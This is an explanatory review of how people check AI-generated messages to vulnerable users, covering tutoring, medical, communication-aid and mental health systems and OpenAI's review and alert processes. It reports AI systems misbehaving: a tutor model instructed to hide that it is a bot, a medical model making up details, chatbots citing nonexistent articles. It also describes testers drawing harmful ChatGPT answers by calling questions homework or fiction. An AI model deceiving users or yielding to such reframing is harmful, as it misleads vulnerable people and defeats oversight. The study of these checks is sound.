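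Their other evidence is a count of different words. With suggestions, 56 of 153 words were unique (37 per cent), compared with 51 of 94 without (54 per cent). But the trainees chose many more words with the tool, and people who add more words to the same few photographs are bound to repeat one another more. The number of different words rose slightly. The finding is plausible, given how many suggestions the trainees accepted unchanged, but this experiment is weak evidence for it. Some sameness is also harmless, since two children who both see a ball can both use the word "ball". The loss comes when standard words replace personal ones, such as a sister's name.

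No child used the displays in either study. The studies measured quality, speed and preference, so they cannot show how much harm a reviewer prevents. To find that out, researchers would have to give some children reviewed displays and others unreviewed ones, then compare how the children communicate months later.

### Pictures of a person's own story

Adults with aphasia often know what they want to say but cannot find the words. *NarrAid* (Hu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that generates a scene they can use to tell a story, so a caregiver does not have to find suitable photographs. The app asks about the time, place, people, actions, objects and emotions, and the person answers by voice or by choosing picture cards. A language model turns the answers into a short narrative, and an image model draws it.

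Six people with aphasia tried the AI tool with their caregivers and compared it with a scene display that did not use AI. Hu and colleagues report that, on five-point scales, the AI tool averaged 4.5 for the accuracy of the stories and 4.67 for the user's sense of control, while the ordinary display averaged 2.67 and 1.5. A study of six pairs over two sessions each is enough to show that the idea is promising, but too small to measure how often the pictures are wrong.

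The storyteller and the caregiver judge the scene together. The storyteller knows what happened but may need the caregiver, who may not have been there, to describe what is wrong with the picture. The image model sometimes drew a person of the wrong gender, which confused users more than a mismatch of race did. Caregivers were hesitant to correct the prompt, so the mistakes they noticed were not always easy to fix. Buttons for changes such as "woman, not man" might suit both storytellers and caregivers better than a text box.

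Hu and colleagues propose that another model should check each scene before it appears and send uncertain cases to a person. A stranger reviewing those cases could remove a distorted face or an offensive stereotype, but might also remove ambiguous pictures that are worth keeping. Some ambiguous pictures in the study led to useful conversation because the pair had to work out together what the scene showed.

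*Human-Centred Evaluation of Text-to-Image Generation Models for Self-expression of Mental Distress* (2025) also had people judge pictures made from their own stories. GPT-4o generated 400 pictures, four for each description. People rated how helpful each picture was, picked the best one and could explain their choice. Software also measured how well the pictures matched the text, but a picture can match closely and still feel wrong to the person who wrote the description. The researchers treated this measure only as a complement to people's ratings.

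### Pictures for easy-read pages

Easy-read documents combine short, concrete sentences with pictures, mainly for people with intellectual disabilities or limited literacy. These readers often cannot compare the simplified text with the original, so a writer or editor has to check that it keeps the original meaning. They also have to check the pictures separately, because a reader who struggles with a sentence may rely on the picture.

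Souayed and colleagues used DALL-E 3 to illustrate 400 simplified sentences in ten visual styles. Asking only for "an accessible image" gave generic and inconsistent results. Detailed instructions that limited the number of objects, spaced them apart and banned text worked better. Of the five layouts they tried, a few objects on a plain background matched the sentences best by CLIP score.

That layout suits "Take your form to the office" better than the sentence about "that magical night in Moscow" in their material, which a reviewer might reasonably decide needs no picture. DALL-E 3 also refused a few requests, mostly ones with many names or with historical or military references, so anyone preparing an easy-read page about a war may have to find the pictures elsewhere.

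Four experts in accessible communication rated the pictures, and some of them had designed material for people with cognitive disabilities. They could judge whether a picture was simple and appropriate, but their ratings don't show whether it helps someone with an intellectual disability understand the sentence. The direct way to find out is to give such readers the page with and without the picture and ask them what it means.

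Even the expert review was hard to finish. The researchers generated 4,000 pictures but cut the number to be rated to 2,000 because of cost and workload. They planned 2,600 ratings, with all four experts rating some of the same pictures, but the experts completed only 976.

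## Checking every message during a live conversation

Checking every message during a live conversation makes the user wait longer for each reply. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) describes an attempt at such checking in five UK secondary schools. A Google model called LearnLM drafted messages to pupils on Eedi's mathematics platform, and a qualified teacher approved each one before the pupil saw it.

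The 165 pupils were aged 13 to 15 and could read and question a reply. But a pupil who has just got a question wrong is badly placed to notice a mistake in the explanation.

### From a wrong answer to a message

Each of Eedi's questions has one right answer and three wrong ones, and each wrong answer corresponds to a known misconception. For example, a pupil asked for the value of 2r² − 4r when r is −2 might pick 0 instead of 16 because she subtracted 8 instead of adding it.

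Her answer alerts a group of tutors on call during the lesson. One of them opens a chat, and the platform randomly assigns that tutor either to write to her unaided or to supervise LearnLM. In a supervised session, the platform sends LearnLM the question, her answer, an explanation of the misconception, the correct working, her year group and her predicted score. It also instructs the model to ask short guiding questions without giving the answer away.

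LearnLM might draft "What happens when you subtract a negative number?" The tutor approves the draft, edits it or writes something else, and the platform sends the result. When the pupil replies, LearnLM drafts another message. The tutors had to revise each draft until they would be happy to send it themselves.

The pupil's screen looked the same with or without LearnLM, although all the pupils had learned during the consent process that their tutors might use AI. LearnLM's instructions were to write as a named tutor and not to reveal that it was a bot. One sample reply for rude pupils was a reminder that "you are speaking to a real person". This is roughly true while a tutor approves every message, but it would become false if a company stopped the review and kept the instructions.

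### What the tutors changed

The 17 tutors reviewed 3,617 drafts over seven weeks. They accepted 2,691 without edits (74.4 per cent) and edited or rewrote the other 926. The median change was 59 characters, and many of the smallest edits removed an emoji.

Tutors most often changed messages to improve the pacing, which accounted for 44.3 per cent of changes. LearnLM often kept prompting a pupil to explain an answer that was already correct, and the tutor stepped in to let the pupil move on. Another 33.6 per cent of changes made a message clearer. In one case, the tutor replaced a question about what subtracting 0 from 20 meant "in this context" with one about how many students were in the class. Tone accounted for 19.5 per cent. One tutor liked to greet pupils she had helped before, which LearnLM could not do because it received no information about earlier sessions.

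So catching errors was the smaller part of the tutors' work. A correct question asked once too often would pass any content policy, and a reviewer has to follow the pupil's mood to know to remove it.

A later audit found no harmful content and five factual errors. LearnLM gave the highest common factor of 6 and 9 as 2, and it put the Chinese word for "triangle" into an English sentence. In the other three drafts it misstated the pupil's answer or a detail of the problem.

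The tutor corrected the highest common factor by changing one character. The paper's headline figure is that tutors approved 76.4 per cent of drafts with "zero or minimal edits", meaning changes of no more than two characters. This draft counts among them despite its mathematical error, so the length of an edit is a poor guide to how much it mattered.

### What the pupils learned

The LearnLM Team compared supervised sessions with two alternatives, sessions by a tutor alone and short hints written in advance. The table gives the estimated percentage of pupils who succeeded on each measure, adjusted for their earlier performance. The brackets show 95 per cent credible intervals, which have a 95 per cent probability of containing the true figure if the statistical model is right.

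| Measure | Written hint | Tutor alone | LearnLM with a tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected the mistake on a second try | 65.4 (63.8–66.9) | 91.2 (88.5–93.6) | 93.0 (90.4–95.3) |
| Got any later question in the unit right | 86.8 (85.7–88.0) | 94.9 (92.6–96.8) | 95.4 (93.1–97.1) |
| Got the first question of the next unit right | 56.2 (54.2–58.2) | 60.7 (55.8–65.4) | 66.2 (61.1–71.2) |

Both kinds of chat were clearly better than the hints at helping pupils correct a mistake, and LearnLM and the tutors did about equally well on that measure. On the next unit, pupils did 5.5 percentage points better after a LearnLM session than after a session with a tutor alone, with an interval from −1.4 to +12.4. The researchers put the probability that LearnLM was better at 93.6 per cent. This is encouraging for a small trial, but there is still a fair chance that the advantage is tiny or absent.

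Pupils could also cancel a chat before the first message arrived. They then got the hint, and the researchers counted them in the hint group. The researchers argue that this could not bias the comparison between LearnLM and the tutors, because pupils did not know which they were waiting for. But if one kind of session was slower to start, more of its impatient pupils would have had time to cancel. The paper does not report waiting times.

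### Errors in the approved drafts

The paper gives the five errors as 0.1 per cent of all 3,617 drafts. However, its appendix on edits describes an audit of the 926 drafts that tutors had changed. After the trial, tutors and researchers sorted these drafts by the reason for the change and flagged any that were false or harmful. The paper does not report that anyone reread the 2,691 drafts that tutors had accepted.

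Tutors had therefore already caught all five errors, and the audit cannot show what share of all errors they caught. They caught every error if the accepted drafts contained none, but only half if those drafts contained five, even though fewer than one accepted draft in 500 would then be wrong. The finding of no harmful content is limited in the same way, because the audit would have excluded any harmful message that a tutor approved.

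Eedi's *AI in Education #7*, a newsletter by Craig Barton, who worked on the project, describes "over 3,000 conversations" without a safeguarding issue. This makes the safety record sound even larger, because 3,617 was the number of drafts. The main comparison of learning results used 467 supervised sessions.

### No group without a tutor

No pupil in the trial used LearnLM unsupervised, so the results cannot separate the effect of the model from the effect of review. LearnLM might have done just as well alone, or the tutors might have prevented some conversations from failing. The tutors might even have reduced the benefit. Eedi's behavioural scientist, Bibi Groot, suspects that LearnLM helped pupils on the next unit by making them explain their reasoning, and the tutors' most common edit was to cut such questions short.

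A teacher approved every message in the trial, but *Research Notes*, a summary from Stanford University, takes the results to suggest that AI can be a reliable teaching tool "on its own".

Other research on AI tutors does not show what human review adds. *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) measured learning among 2,383 people practising for the GRE, an admissions test for graduate study, and found that AI tutoring produced gains equivalent to those from expert human tutors. One AI tutor cost about half a cent per percentage point gained, too little to pay a reviewer. But people applying to graduate school can check a tutor's reply far better than most 13-year-olds. *AI mathematics tutors weaker than human counterparts*, published by Cambridge University Press & Assessment in December 2026, reports that AI teaching was largely accurate but less effective than one-to-one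 human tuition. To measure the effect of review, researchers would have to compare the same model with and without a reviewer, on the same kind of pupil.

### The second Eedi trial

Eedi and Google DeepMind began a larger trial in April 2026. Eedi's *Launched* gives its size as 1,525 pupils in ten schools, somewhat more than the 1,200 in the AEA RCT Registry's *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics* (2026). Each pupil stays in one of four groups throughout:

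- standard Eedi videos and practice
- a human tutor alone
- a supervised AI tutor that knows the question and the misconception
- a supervised AI tutor that also knows the pupil's past results and misconceptions

The main outcome is the pupil's score on STAR Maths, an independent standardised test, which measures lasting learning better than the pupil's answer to the next question on the same platform. Keeping each pupil in the same group also lets the effects of each kind of tutoring build up over a term.

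Comparing how often tutors edit messages in the two AI groups could help people who design review see what tutors contribute. If the better-informed model needs fewer corrections, some of what tutors contributed in 2025 was information that a platform can supply. If tutors edit it just as often, their contribution was probably judgement about the pupil's state at that moment. The registry does not list the number of edits among the trial's outcomes, but Eedi could count them.

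A tutor again reviews every AI message, so this trial will not show what happens without review. Eedi promised results for summer 2026 and later said September in its newsletter, but it does not appear to have published any by early December.

Eedi plans to stop checking every message and instead have a moderator step in when software flags a conversation. *Bridging the Gap* (Goel, 2026) registers a trial that started in 28 schools in September 2026. The AI tutor opens a dialogue after a wrong answer, and a human tutor joins when a pupil asks for help. The registration doesn't describe any review of individual messages. The control group has ordinary lessons without Eedi, so the trial will measure the effect of Eedi as a whole, not the effect of removing the reviewer.

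### Separating the conversation from the advice

Eedi's tutors had to keep up with the pupil, but Google has tested a medical system that talks to patients without a human reviewer and needs one only to check its advice before the patient receives it. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) used a version of AMIE, Google's experimental system for medical interviews. It asks about symptoms and medical history but withholds individual medical advice, which they define as a diagnosis or a recommendation tailored to the patient.

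Patients ask for advice anyway. When one asked whether the problem could be cancer, AMIE replied that it understood the worry but could not discuss specific possibilities. A second model screens each reply before the patient sees it and rewrites any that contains advice, with up to three attempts per turn. At the end, AMIE summarises what the patient said and asks them to confirm it.

AMIE then writes a medical note and a draft message with a diagnosis and next steps. A physician sees the full conversation, the note and the draft side by side, and can edit the note and the draft. The patient receives no advice until the physician either sends the message or arranges a follow-up consultation.

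Actors played patients in 60 scripted cases, going through each case with AMIE, with an early-career physician, and with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant, two professions that often work under a physician's oversight. AMIE and the clinicians had to follow the same rule against giving advice. Twenty physicians with more experience reviewed the notes and messages without knowing who had done each interview, and independent physicians judged the results.

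AMIE followed the rule in 90.0 per cent of cases, about as often as the nurse practitioners and physician assistants (91.7 per cent) and more often than the early-career physicians (71.7 per cent). An automatic scorer rated AMIE's leading diagnosis correct in 81.7 per cent of cases, compared with 63.3 and 53.3 per cent for the two human groups respectively. The reviewing physicians sent AMIE's message, sometimes after editing it, in 93.3 per cent of cases.

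The one case in ten where AMIE may have broken the rule matters because no human reviewed its replies at that stage before the patient saw them. The researchers found no reply that definitely contained advice. In one borderline case, AMIE told a patient that a more detailed log of blood pressure readings would help, "but for now, that's fine". Only one person rated each conversation, and it is hard to decide what counts as medical advice. In an earlier exercise, three raters labelling 1,309 turns of dialogue for medical advice agreed 80 per cent of the time.

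The physicians' edits did not clearly help. The independent judges found that edits to AMIE's diagnoses improved 4 of the 60 cases and made 13 worse, and they found no statistically significant improvement across the measures of care. Vedadi and colleagues suggest that the two sets of physicians had different purposes, such as billing or explaining things to the patient. The reviewers also often shortened the note by cutting AMIE's reasons for its diagnosis, which may have lowered its scores. They did consistently correct details that AMIE had made up. As in the Eedi trial, a reviewer can fix some faults while also changing much that was already good enough.

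Review took physicians about 40 per cent less time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study. They still found it mentally demanding, partly because AMIE wrote long notes. Some also wanted to contact the patient directly, but the system did not let them.

This design would suit many vulnerable users less well than it suited the actors, who knew their scripts. Suppose the man with dementia mistakenly tells AMIE that he has not taken his evening tablet. AMIE puts this in its summary, he confirms it, and the physician receives a clear but false account. His daughter, who could correct it, is not part of the conversation. He also needs an answer before he takes a second tablet, and a physician may not read the note for hours.

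AMIE has since talked to real patients under closer supervision. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), a physician watched each chat live through a shared screen without approving individual messages. The physician had to interrupt if anyone was at immediate risk of harm, if the conversation seriously distressed the patient or could lead to clinical harm, or if the patient asked to stop. Supervising this way avoids a delay before each reply, but the patient may read a harmful message before the physician can interrupt, and the physician has to watch the whole conversation.

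### Running a live review queue

A reviewer needs to see enough context to judge the next message. In one test case, AMIE left pain in the upper right abdomen out of its reasoning and so rated gallbladder inflammation as less likely. A physician who saw only the note could not have spotted this, so the screen should show the full conversation. Providing enough context is unusually easy in mathematics, because the question and the correct working fit beside the draft. Someone reviewing messages to a grieving widower has no correct answer to check against and may need to know what he said last week.

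A time limit on review keeps users from waiting indefinitely, but the right limit depends on the conversation. Vedadi and colleagues describe Mo, a medical chat service from the French insurer Alan, where a general practitioner must rate every reply within 15 minutes. A wait that long would end most tutoring sessions. When the LearnLM Team tested how many pupils a tutor could handle, they treated more than a minute of inactivity as a sign that the tutor was overloaded.

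In that test, six tutors worked while six colleagues played pupils and opened a new chat every minute. The test stopped when the tutor pressed a "HELP" button or went quiet for over a minute. Tutors working alone had an average of 2.3 chats open at that point, and tutors supervising LearnLM had 3.5. Tutors could no longer keep up at these levels, so a service should schedule fewer chats per tutor.

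Supervised sessions also lasted longer, at 5.1 minutes compared with 3.9. Together these figures imply that a tutor could handle about 41 supervised sessions an hour, or 35 without AI, if they always worked at their limit. The estimated cost fell from £1.00 to £0.86 a session. Almost all of the £0.86 is the tutor's pay, since the model cost less than half a penny. Checking every message therefore saves much less than using an AI tutor without a reviewer would.

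Checking every message also leaves the reviewer little time to think. A typical supervised session had about eight turns. With 3.5 chats open, a new draft would arrive roughly every 11 seconds, or every 22 seconds if half of those turns were the pupil's.

Suppose a pupil takes 30 seconds to read and answer a message, the tutor takes 10 seconds to check a draft, and the model writes instantly. Each conversation then needs the tutor once every 40 seconds, so the tutor can handle four without a queue forming. A fifth makes every pupil wait 10 seconds longer for each message. In general, if the user takes *t* seconds and the check takes *s*, the limit is (*t* + *s*)/*s* conversations. In practice, drafts arrive in clusters, so queues form with fewer conversations.

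The formula is misleading for people who communicate slowly. If an AAC user takes five minutes to compose a reply, the formula allows a reviewer 31 conversations at once. No reviewer could remember 31 people's circumstances, and rereading each conversation would take far longer than 10 seconds. A service for such users should base its limit on how many conversations a reviewer can keep in mind.

A service needs a safe message to send when the reviewer is late. Releasing the unchecked draft would remove the protection when the reviewer is busiest. Eedi's pupils got a prewritten hint if they cancelled a chat, and a service could use similar material when a check takes too long. For the man asking about his tablet, the message could be "I'm checking with your daughter. Please wait before taking anything." Someone has to approve that wording in advance for his particular medicines, and it should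 stay on the screen in case he forgets that he asked. If a device speaks in the user's own name, the user should have chosen even a phrase like "give me a moment".

Finally, the system should record each draft, what the reviewer did with it and what the user received. Eedi kept such a log, from which the researchers learned that tutors stepped in mostly to adjust the pace. The researchers could also use the log to answer the question their audit left open, by rereading all 2,691 accepted drafts. At 10 seconds each, this would take one person about seven and a half hours.

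## Checking flagged or delivered messages

Eedi's tutors could approve every message because pupils wrote during lessons, when tutors were on call. People use a mental health chatbot at home and at any hour, and some send hundreds of messages. A service that cannot pay someone to read each reply in time either lets users see faulty replies before staff do, or uses software to choose which replies staff read and misses the faulty ones it doesn't flag. OpenAI accepts both problems with ChatGPT. Its staff read only flagged conversations, after users have received the replies.

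### Reading every reply after delivery

*Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, 2025) tested Therabot, a chatbot that offers therapy by text message. The researchers used advertisements on Meta's platforms to recruit 210 adults with major depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. They randomly gave 106 access to Therabot and put the other 104 on a waiting list. For four weeks the users got a daily prompt to write to Therabot, and for another four weeks they could continue without prompts.

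Clinicians and researchers read Therabot's replies after users had received them. Staff contacted users 13 times to correct inappropriate replies, such as those that gave medical advice. They also stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as a user writing about suicide.

The corrections addressed faults in what the chatbot wrote, while the safety interventions responded to the state of the user, and Therabot's replies then may have been good. Therabot also had a model that screened messages for crisis language. Such a model might well detect a message about suicide, but it isn't designed to flag a calm paragraph about changing the dose of an antidepressant, so someone has to read the replies to find one.

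About 95 per cent of the people with access used Therabot, sending an average of 260 messages each. If Therabot answered each message once, staff had about 26,000 replies to read and corrected roughly one in 2,000. At ten seconds a reply, reading them all would take 73 hours, or more than five hours for each correction.

This estimate could be too high or too low. If the 260 messages cover only the first four weeks but the corrections cover all eight, staff read more replies per correction than estimated. If staff dealt with several bad replies in one contact, faults were more common than the count implies. The estimate also counts only the 13 corrections, which leaves out any faults that staff missed. If they missed as many as they corrected, the true rate was one in 1,000.

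In all three diagnostic groups, symptoms improved more among people with access to Therabot than among those on the waiting list. Staff read Therabot's replies to every user, so the trial tested the chatbot and its supervision together.

The counts also do not carry over easily to a public service. Therabot ran on Falcon-7B and LLaMA 2-70B, which are far weaker than current models, so a newer system might need fewer corrections. But the number of safety interventions is more likely to be an underestimate. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* (Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) notes that the trial excluded people with suicidal thoughts, severe depression, mania or psychosis. Staff still had to step in 15 times among about a hundred users, and a service open to anyone would also attract the people the trial excluded.

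### What other mental health chatbots do

Few other developers supervise their chatbots this closely. Olisaeloka and colleagues reviewed studies published between 2023 and 2025 on 21 generative mental health chatbots from 11 countries. They describe some human involvement during use for only seven of the chatbots. For one of these, ComPeer, researchers simply kept in touch with participants. The studies report no human monitoring for most of the other 14.

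Three of the seven had a professional following the sessions. Trained counsellors supervised VCounselor's replies in real time. Therapists controlled ExpandXR, an augmented reality program in which AI characters take part in exposure exercises, and could stop a scene at any point. In Britain's National Health Service, clinicians monitored the conversations of patients who used Limbic Care alongside group therapy. These arrangements depend on a clinic that already has staff for these patients.

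Clare and Emohaa used flags instead. In Clare, a separate model checked users' messages and the chatbot's replies before they were sent. The developers deliberately set this model to over-flag so that human moderators could sort the harmless cases from the harmful ones. When Clare detected a safety concern, it also directed the user to crisis services and blocked further use of the app. Blocking prevents another bad reply, but a mistaken flag can cut off support for someone who is only sad.

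Another system in the review responded to flags without involving a person. When it detected talk of suicide or self-harm, it bypassed ChatGPT and immediately sent a prewritten message with a crisis line number, so a model could not introduce errors into it. However, a fixed message cannot respond to the details of what the person said, and it appears only if the software recognises the danger.

Olisaeloka and colleagues also collected the failures that the studies documented. HopeBot, which screens people for depression, answered simulated suicidal messages with general reassurance and did not direct the user to emergency care. Another chatbot cited articles that do not exist. The developers of Woebot recorded no serious harm but four undesired replies, one of which endorsed being hungover after drinking.

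Only the Woebot and Therabot trials formally monitored harmful events, and none of the 21 studies defined what would count as one. A chatbot may have no reported failures because nobody read its replies. The reviewers write that chatbots with several layers of safeguards consistently appeared to do better than simpler ones. This is plausible, but the studies did not compare the designs directly, and the teams that looked hardest for faults were the most likely to find them.

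Olisaeloka and colleagues doubt that anyone could read every exchange outside a trial. They favour software that sorts conversations by risk and sends the worrying ones to a person.

### The share of faults that flagging can catch

In flag-triggered review, a fault gets corrected only if the software flags it and a reviewer then notices and fixes it. The software is usually a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, in this case "send to a person" and "leave alone". Its sensitivity is the share of faulty replies that it flags. Therefore:

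share of faults caught = classifier's sensitivity × reviewer's detection rate

If the classifier flags 80 per cent of the faulty replies and the reviewer adequately corrects 70 per cent of those flagged, together they correct 56 per cent (0.80 × 0.70). Out of 100 faulty replies, 20 never reach the reviewer, and the reviewer sees another 24 but doesn't adequately correct them.

The total cannot exceed the classifier's sensitivity. This service would still miss 20 faults with a perfect reviewer, because those faults carry no flag, and 30 with a perfect classifier and the same reviewer. Improving the weaker stage usually helps more. Here, ten more points of reviewer detection would raise the total from 56 to 64 per cent, while ten more points of classifier sensitivity would raise it to 63.

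The detection rate in the formula has to be measured on flagged replies. A rate measured when people read every reply could mislead, because the faults that software flags may be the blatant ones that people also spot easily. If users have already received the replies, the result has to be multiplied by the share of corrections that arrive in time. If half do, 56 per cent becomes 28 per cent.

Most classifiers give each reply a score, and the service sets the threshold at which a reply goes to a person. Lowering the threshold raises the sensitivity, so more of the faulty replies are flagged, along with more harmless replies that resemble them. Because harmless replies are much more common, they make up most of the extra reading.

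Suppose a service sends 200,000 replies and 100 are faulty, which matches the rate at which Therabot's staff made corrections. A reviewer spends ten seconds on each reply and corrects 70 per cent of the faults that come up. The performance of the classifier in this table is invented for illustration:

| What the reviewer reads | Replies read | Hours of reading | Faults corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
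| High threshold: flags 80% of faulty and 1% of harmless replies | 2,079 | 6 | 56 |
| Low threshold: flags 90% of faulty and 5% of harmless replies | 10,085 | 28 | 63 |
| Everything | 200,000 | 556 | 70 |

With the high threshold, each correction takes about six minutes of reading. Lowering the threshold yields seven more corrections at about three hours each, and reading everything yields the last seven at about 75 hours each. Three hours of reading is worthwhile if the fault could kill someone, but not if it is a clumsy sentence. Because users talk to Clare about their mental health, its developers had good reason to flag too much, provided the moderators could keep up.

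The table's figures hold only if the reviewer stays equally alert throughout. At the high threshold, one flagged reply in 26 is faulty, and at the low threshold only one in 112. If the extra false alarms at the low threshold reduced the reviewer's detection rate from 70 to 62 per cent, the reviewer would catch no more faults than at the high threshold, despite reading almost five times as much.

A service that reads only flagged replies cannot calculate its own sensitivity, because it doesn't see the faulty replies that the classifier missed. Staff can estimate it by reading a random sample of unflagged replies. If they read 1,000 and find no faults, the true rate of faulty unflagged replies is probably below 3 in 1,000. (With no faults in a sample of *n*, the upper end of a 95 per cent confidence interval is about 3/*n*.) To show that fewer than one unflagged reply in 2,000 is faulty, they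 would need to read about 6,000 and find no faults, which takes about 17 hours at ten seconds each. The bound may still be too low if readers overlook faults, because they count those replies as good.

### Human review at OpenAI

OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) put ChatGPT's audience at more than 900 million people a week. If each of them got only ten replies a week and each reply took ten seconds to read, reading them all would take about 625,000 people working full time. OpenAI therefore has to choose what its staff read. According to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a reprint of a New York Times investigation from November 2025, OpenAI's investigations team looked for fraud, foreign influence and child exploitation, but the company did not at first search for signs of self-harm or psychological distress.

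OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most*, from August 2025, describes a small team that reviewed conversations in which users were planning to harm others. The team could ban accounts. In September 2025 OpenAI introduced parental controls, which let parents link their account to a teenager's and receive alerts in some emergencies.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the procedure in more detail, mainly for threats of violence. Classifiers, lists of blocked terms and other software scan for warning signs. A trained reviewer then reads the flagged exchange and the surrounding conversation, and checks the user's behaviour over time. The reviewer can dismiss the case, find a breach of policy or pass it on for closer investigation. Reviewers see the wider pattern only after something has been flagged.

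Software and reviewers together decide whether to alert a linked parent when a teenager is in acute distress. The parent cannot read the conversation, and OpenAI shares only what it thinks is necessary to keep the teenager safe.

In May 2026 OpenAI extended the idea to adults with Trusted Contact, which it describes in *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026). Suppose a woman names her brother in her settings, and he accepts the invitation within the one-week limit. If she later writes about self-harm in a way that the software rates as a serious concern, ChatGPT tells her that OpenAI may notify her brother and suggests ways to start a conversation with him herself. A small team of specially trained people then reviews the situation. If they share the concern, her brother gets a short message by email, text or app saying that self-harm came up and encouraging him to check on her. He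 does not see what she wrote. Either of them can end the arrangement at any time.

A person reviews each of these notifications before it goes out, so a false alarm reaches the brother only if both the software and the reviewer get it wrong. The reviewer could also mistakenly block a warning the brother needed. OpenAI does not give figures for either error.

Trusted Contact combines a moderator, who judges the text, with a partner, who knows the person and can visit her. But if ChatGPT gave her dangerous information, the alert does not correct it, and her brother cannot correct it either because, to protect her privacy, he is not told what ChatGPT said. The feature also would not have helped the man who might take his tablet twice. He is confused about a dose, not talking about self-harm, and he would have had to set the feature up himself.

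### How long an alert takes

OpenAI aims to review Trusted Contact cases in under an hour. That is fast for a company of its size, but four times as long as the French medical chat service Mo gives a doctor for each reply. In an earlier assessment, Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that rates media for families, found that alerts to parents about suicide or self-harm frequently took more than 24 hours to arrive.

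Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* attributes the problem to having too few reviewers for the volume of messages. It describes a "tiny group" that has to search millions of messages and cannot keep up with the disturbing ones. Even a small shortage of reviewers causes growing delays. If 100 flags arrive every hour and the team can clear 90, the backlog grows by ten an hour. After nine hours, a new flag waits an hour before anyone opens it, and after a full day, two hours and forty minutes. Taking the most urgent cases first protects some users but makes others wait longer. Raising the threshold for a flag would shorten the queue, but the software would miss more people.

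### Testing the parent alerts

OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections for users aged 13 to 17, on August 18, 2026. Common Sense Media's testing arm, the Youth AI Safety Institute, tried more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch. Its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, published in October, reports that testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, and no parent account got an alert. Alerts came only for accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. The Institute, which gets some of its funding from companies whose products it tests, inferred that alerts depend on an account's history rather than on how serious a message is.

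Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reports that OpenAI disputed the findings and defended the way it links accounts. A parent needs one alert for each crisis, not one for each message, so the figures in the headline do not amount to a success rate of less than half a per cent. The dozen accounts that triggered no alerts are better evidence that something is wrong.

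Another figure that circulated in late November was that two of four linked parent accounts had received no warning during dangerous conversations. The commentator Markus Brinsa, in *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid*, attributes it to the Center for Countering Digital Harm, a campaigning research group that was called the Center for Countering Digital Hate until this year. The Center ran the test between October 13 and 16 and published the results in its report *Safety Not Found*.

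Its researchers created accounts for four imaginary 13-year-olds, one each in the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom and Ireland. They linked each account to a parent's and waited at least a day. They then used each account to ask the free version of ChatGPT the same 30 questions about eating disorders, drugs, and suicide and self-harm, starting a new conversation for each question. The British and Irish parents received a warning within 15 minutes of the first question about suicide and self-harm. The American and Canadian parents had received nothing at least five days after the testing ended.

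The researchers judged 49 of the 120 first answers harmful, or 41 per cent. They then spent up to 20 more minutes on each of the other 71, often calling the question homework or fiction, and raised the total to 98. Brinsa points out that neither figure measures how often an ordinary teenager gets a bad answer. OpenAI said it was reviewing the findings and objected that the Center does not apply its method consistently across AI products.

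Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026), which summarises the Center's press release, gives a harsher account of the alerts, in which ChatGPT failed to notify parents "in almost all cases". The accounts probably differ because they count different things. Two of the four parents received an alert, but the 120 tests produced only three alerts in all, two for the Irish parent and one for the British parent. None concerned eating disorders, although the researchers had found half of the first answers on that topic harmful.

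Four accounts are far too few to estimate a failure rate. If they were a random sample, two failures in four would fit a true rate anywhere between about 7 and 93 per cent. The test is more useful for checking the Institute's explanation. The British and Irish accounts did not have weeks of sensitive history, yet the parents got a warning within minutes, so a long history cannot be a strict requirement. OpenAI may have changed the system since the Institute's tests, or the system may work differently in different countries.

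The quick alerts also suggest that delay was not the problem with the other two accounts. An alert requires the software to flag the conversation, a reviewer to agree and the message to arrive, and any of these steps could have failed. A reviewer might have recognised a string of unrelated questions, each in a new conversation, as a test and dismissed it. Only OpenAI has the records that would show which step failed. Families would learn far more from the number of flags, dismissals and alerts than from another test with four accounts.

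Until those numbers exist, the lack of an alert can give parents only limited reassurance. Suppose alerts reach parents in half of real crises and almost never go out otherwise. A week without an alert then halves the odds that a child is in crisis. If the odds were 1 to 50 at the start of the week, they are now 1 to 100. A parent who was worried enough to link the accounts still has reason to ask how the child is doing.

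## How often human reviewers catch errors

The best direct measurements of how often reviewers catch errors come from doctors checking AI-drafted replies to patients. There does not seem to be a comparable figure for communication partners. The vocabulary experiment by Zastudil and colleagues allows only a rough estimate. The catch rate can't be estimated from the Eedi trial, because *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* reports only the errors that the tutors themselves flagged.

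The closest measurement outside medicine comes from *EduPanel* (2026), which describes an AI system that rates teaching videos. Researchers planted wrong ratings among the correct ones and asked experts how far they agreed with each. The experts caught 44 per cent of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10 per cent of the correct ratings. They caught 55 per cent of the ratings that were off by four points, but only 29 per cent of those off by two. A teacher who reviews an AI-generated worksheet makes a similar judgement, though usually the teacher also knows the pupil.

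### Twenty doctors and four faulty drafts

Some American clinics now use a language model to draft doctors' replies to questions that patients send through an online portal. In April 2025 Biro and colleagues published a test of how well doctors check these drafts. According to PcMED Project's summary, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians from 13 sites around Baltimore and Washington each reviewed 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies. They could edit each draft before "sending" it. Four of the drafts contained errors.

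Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists four errors in AI-drafted messages. One draft had a typing error in the name of a medication, and another gave outdated guidance on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth gave general advice about stomach viruses for a child with signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

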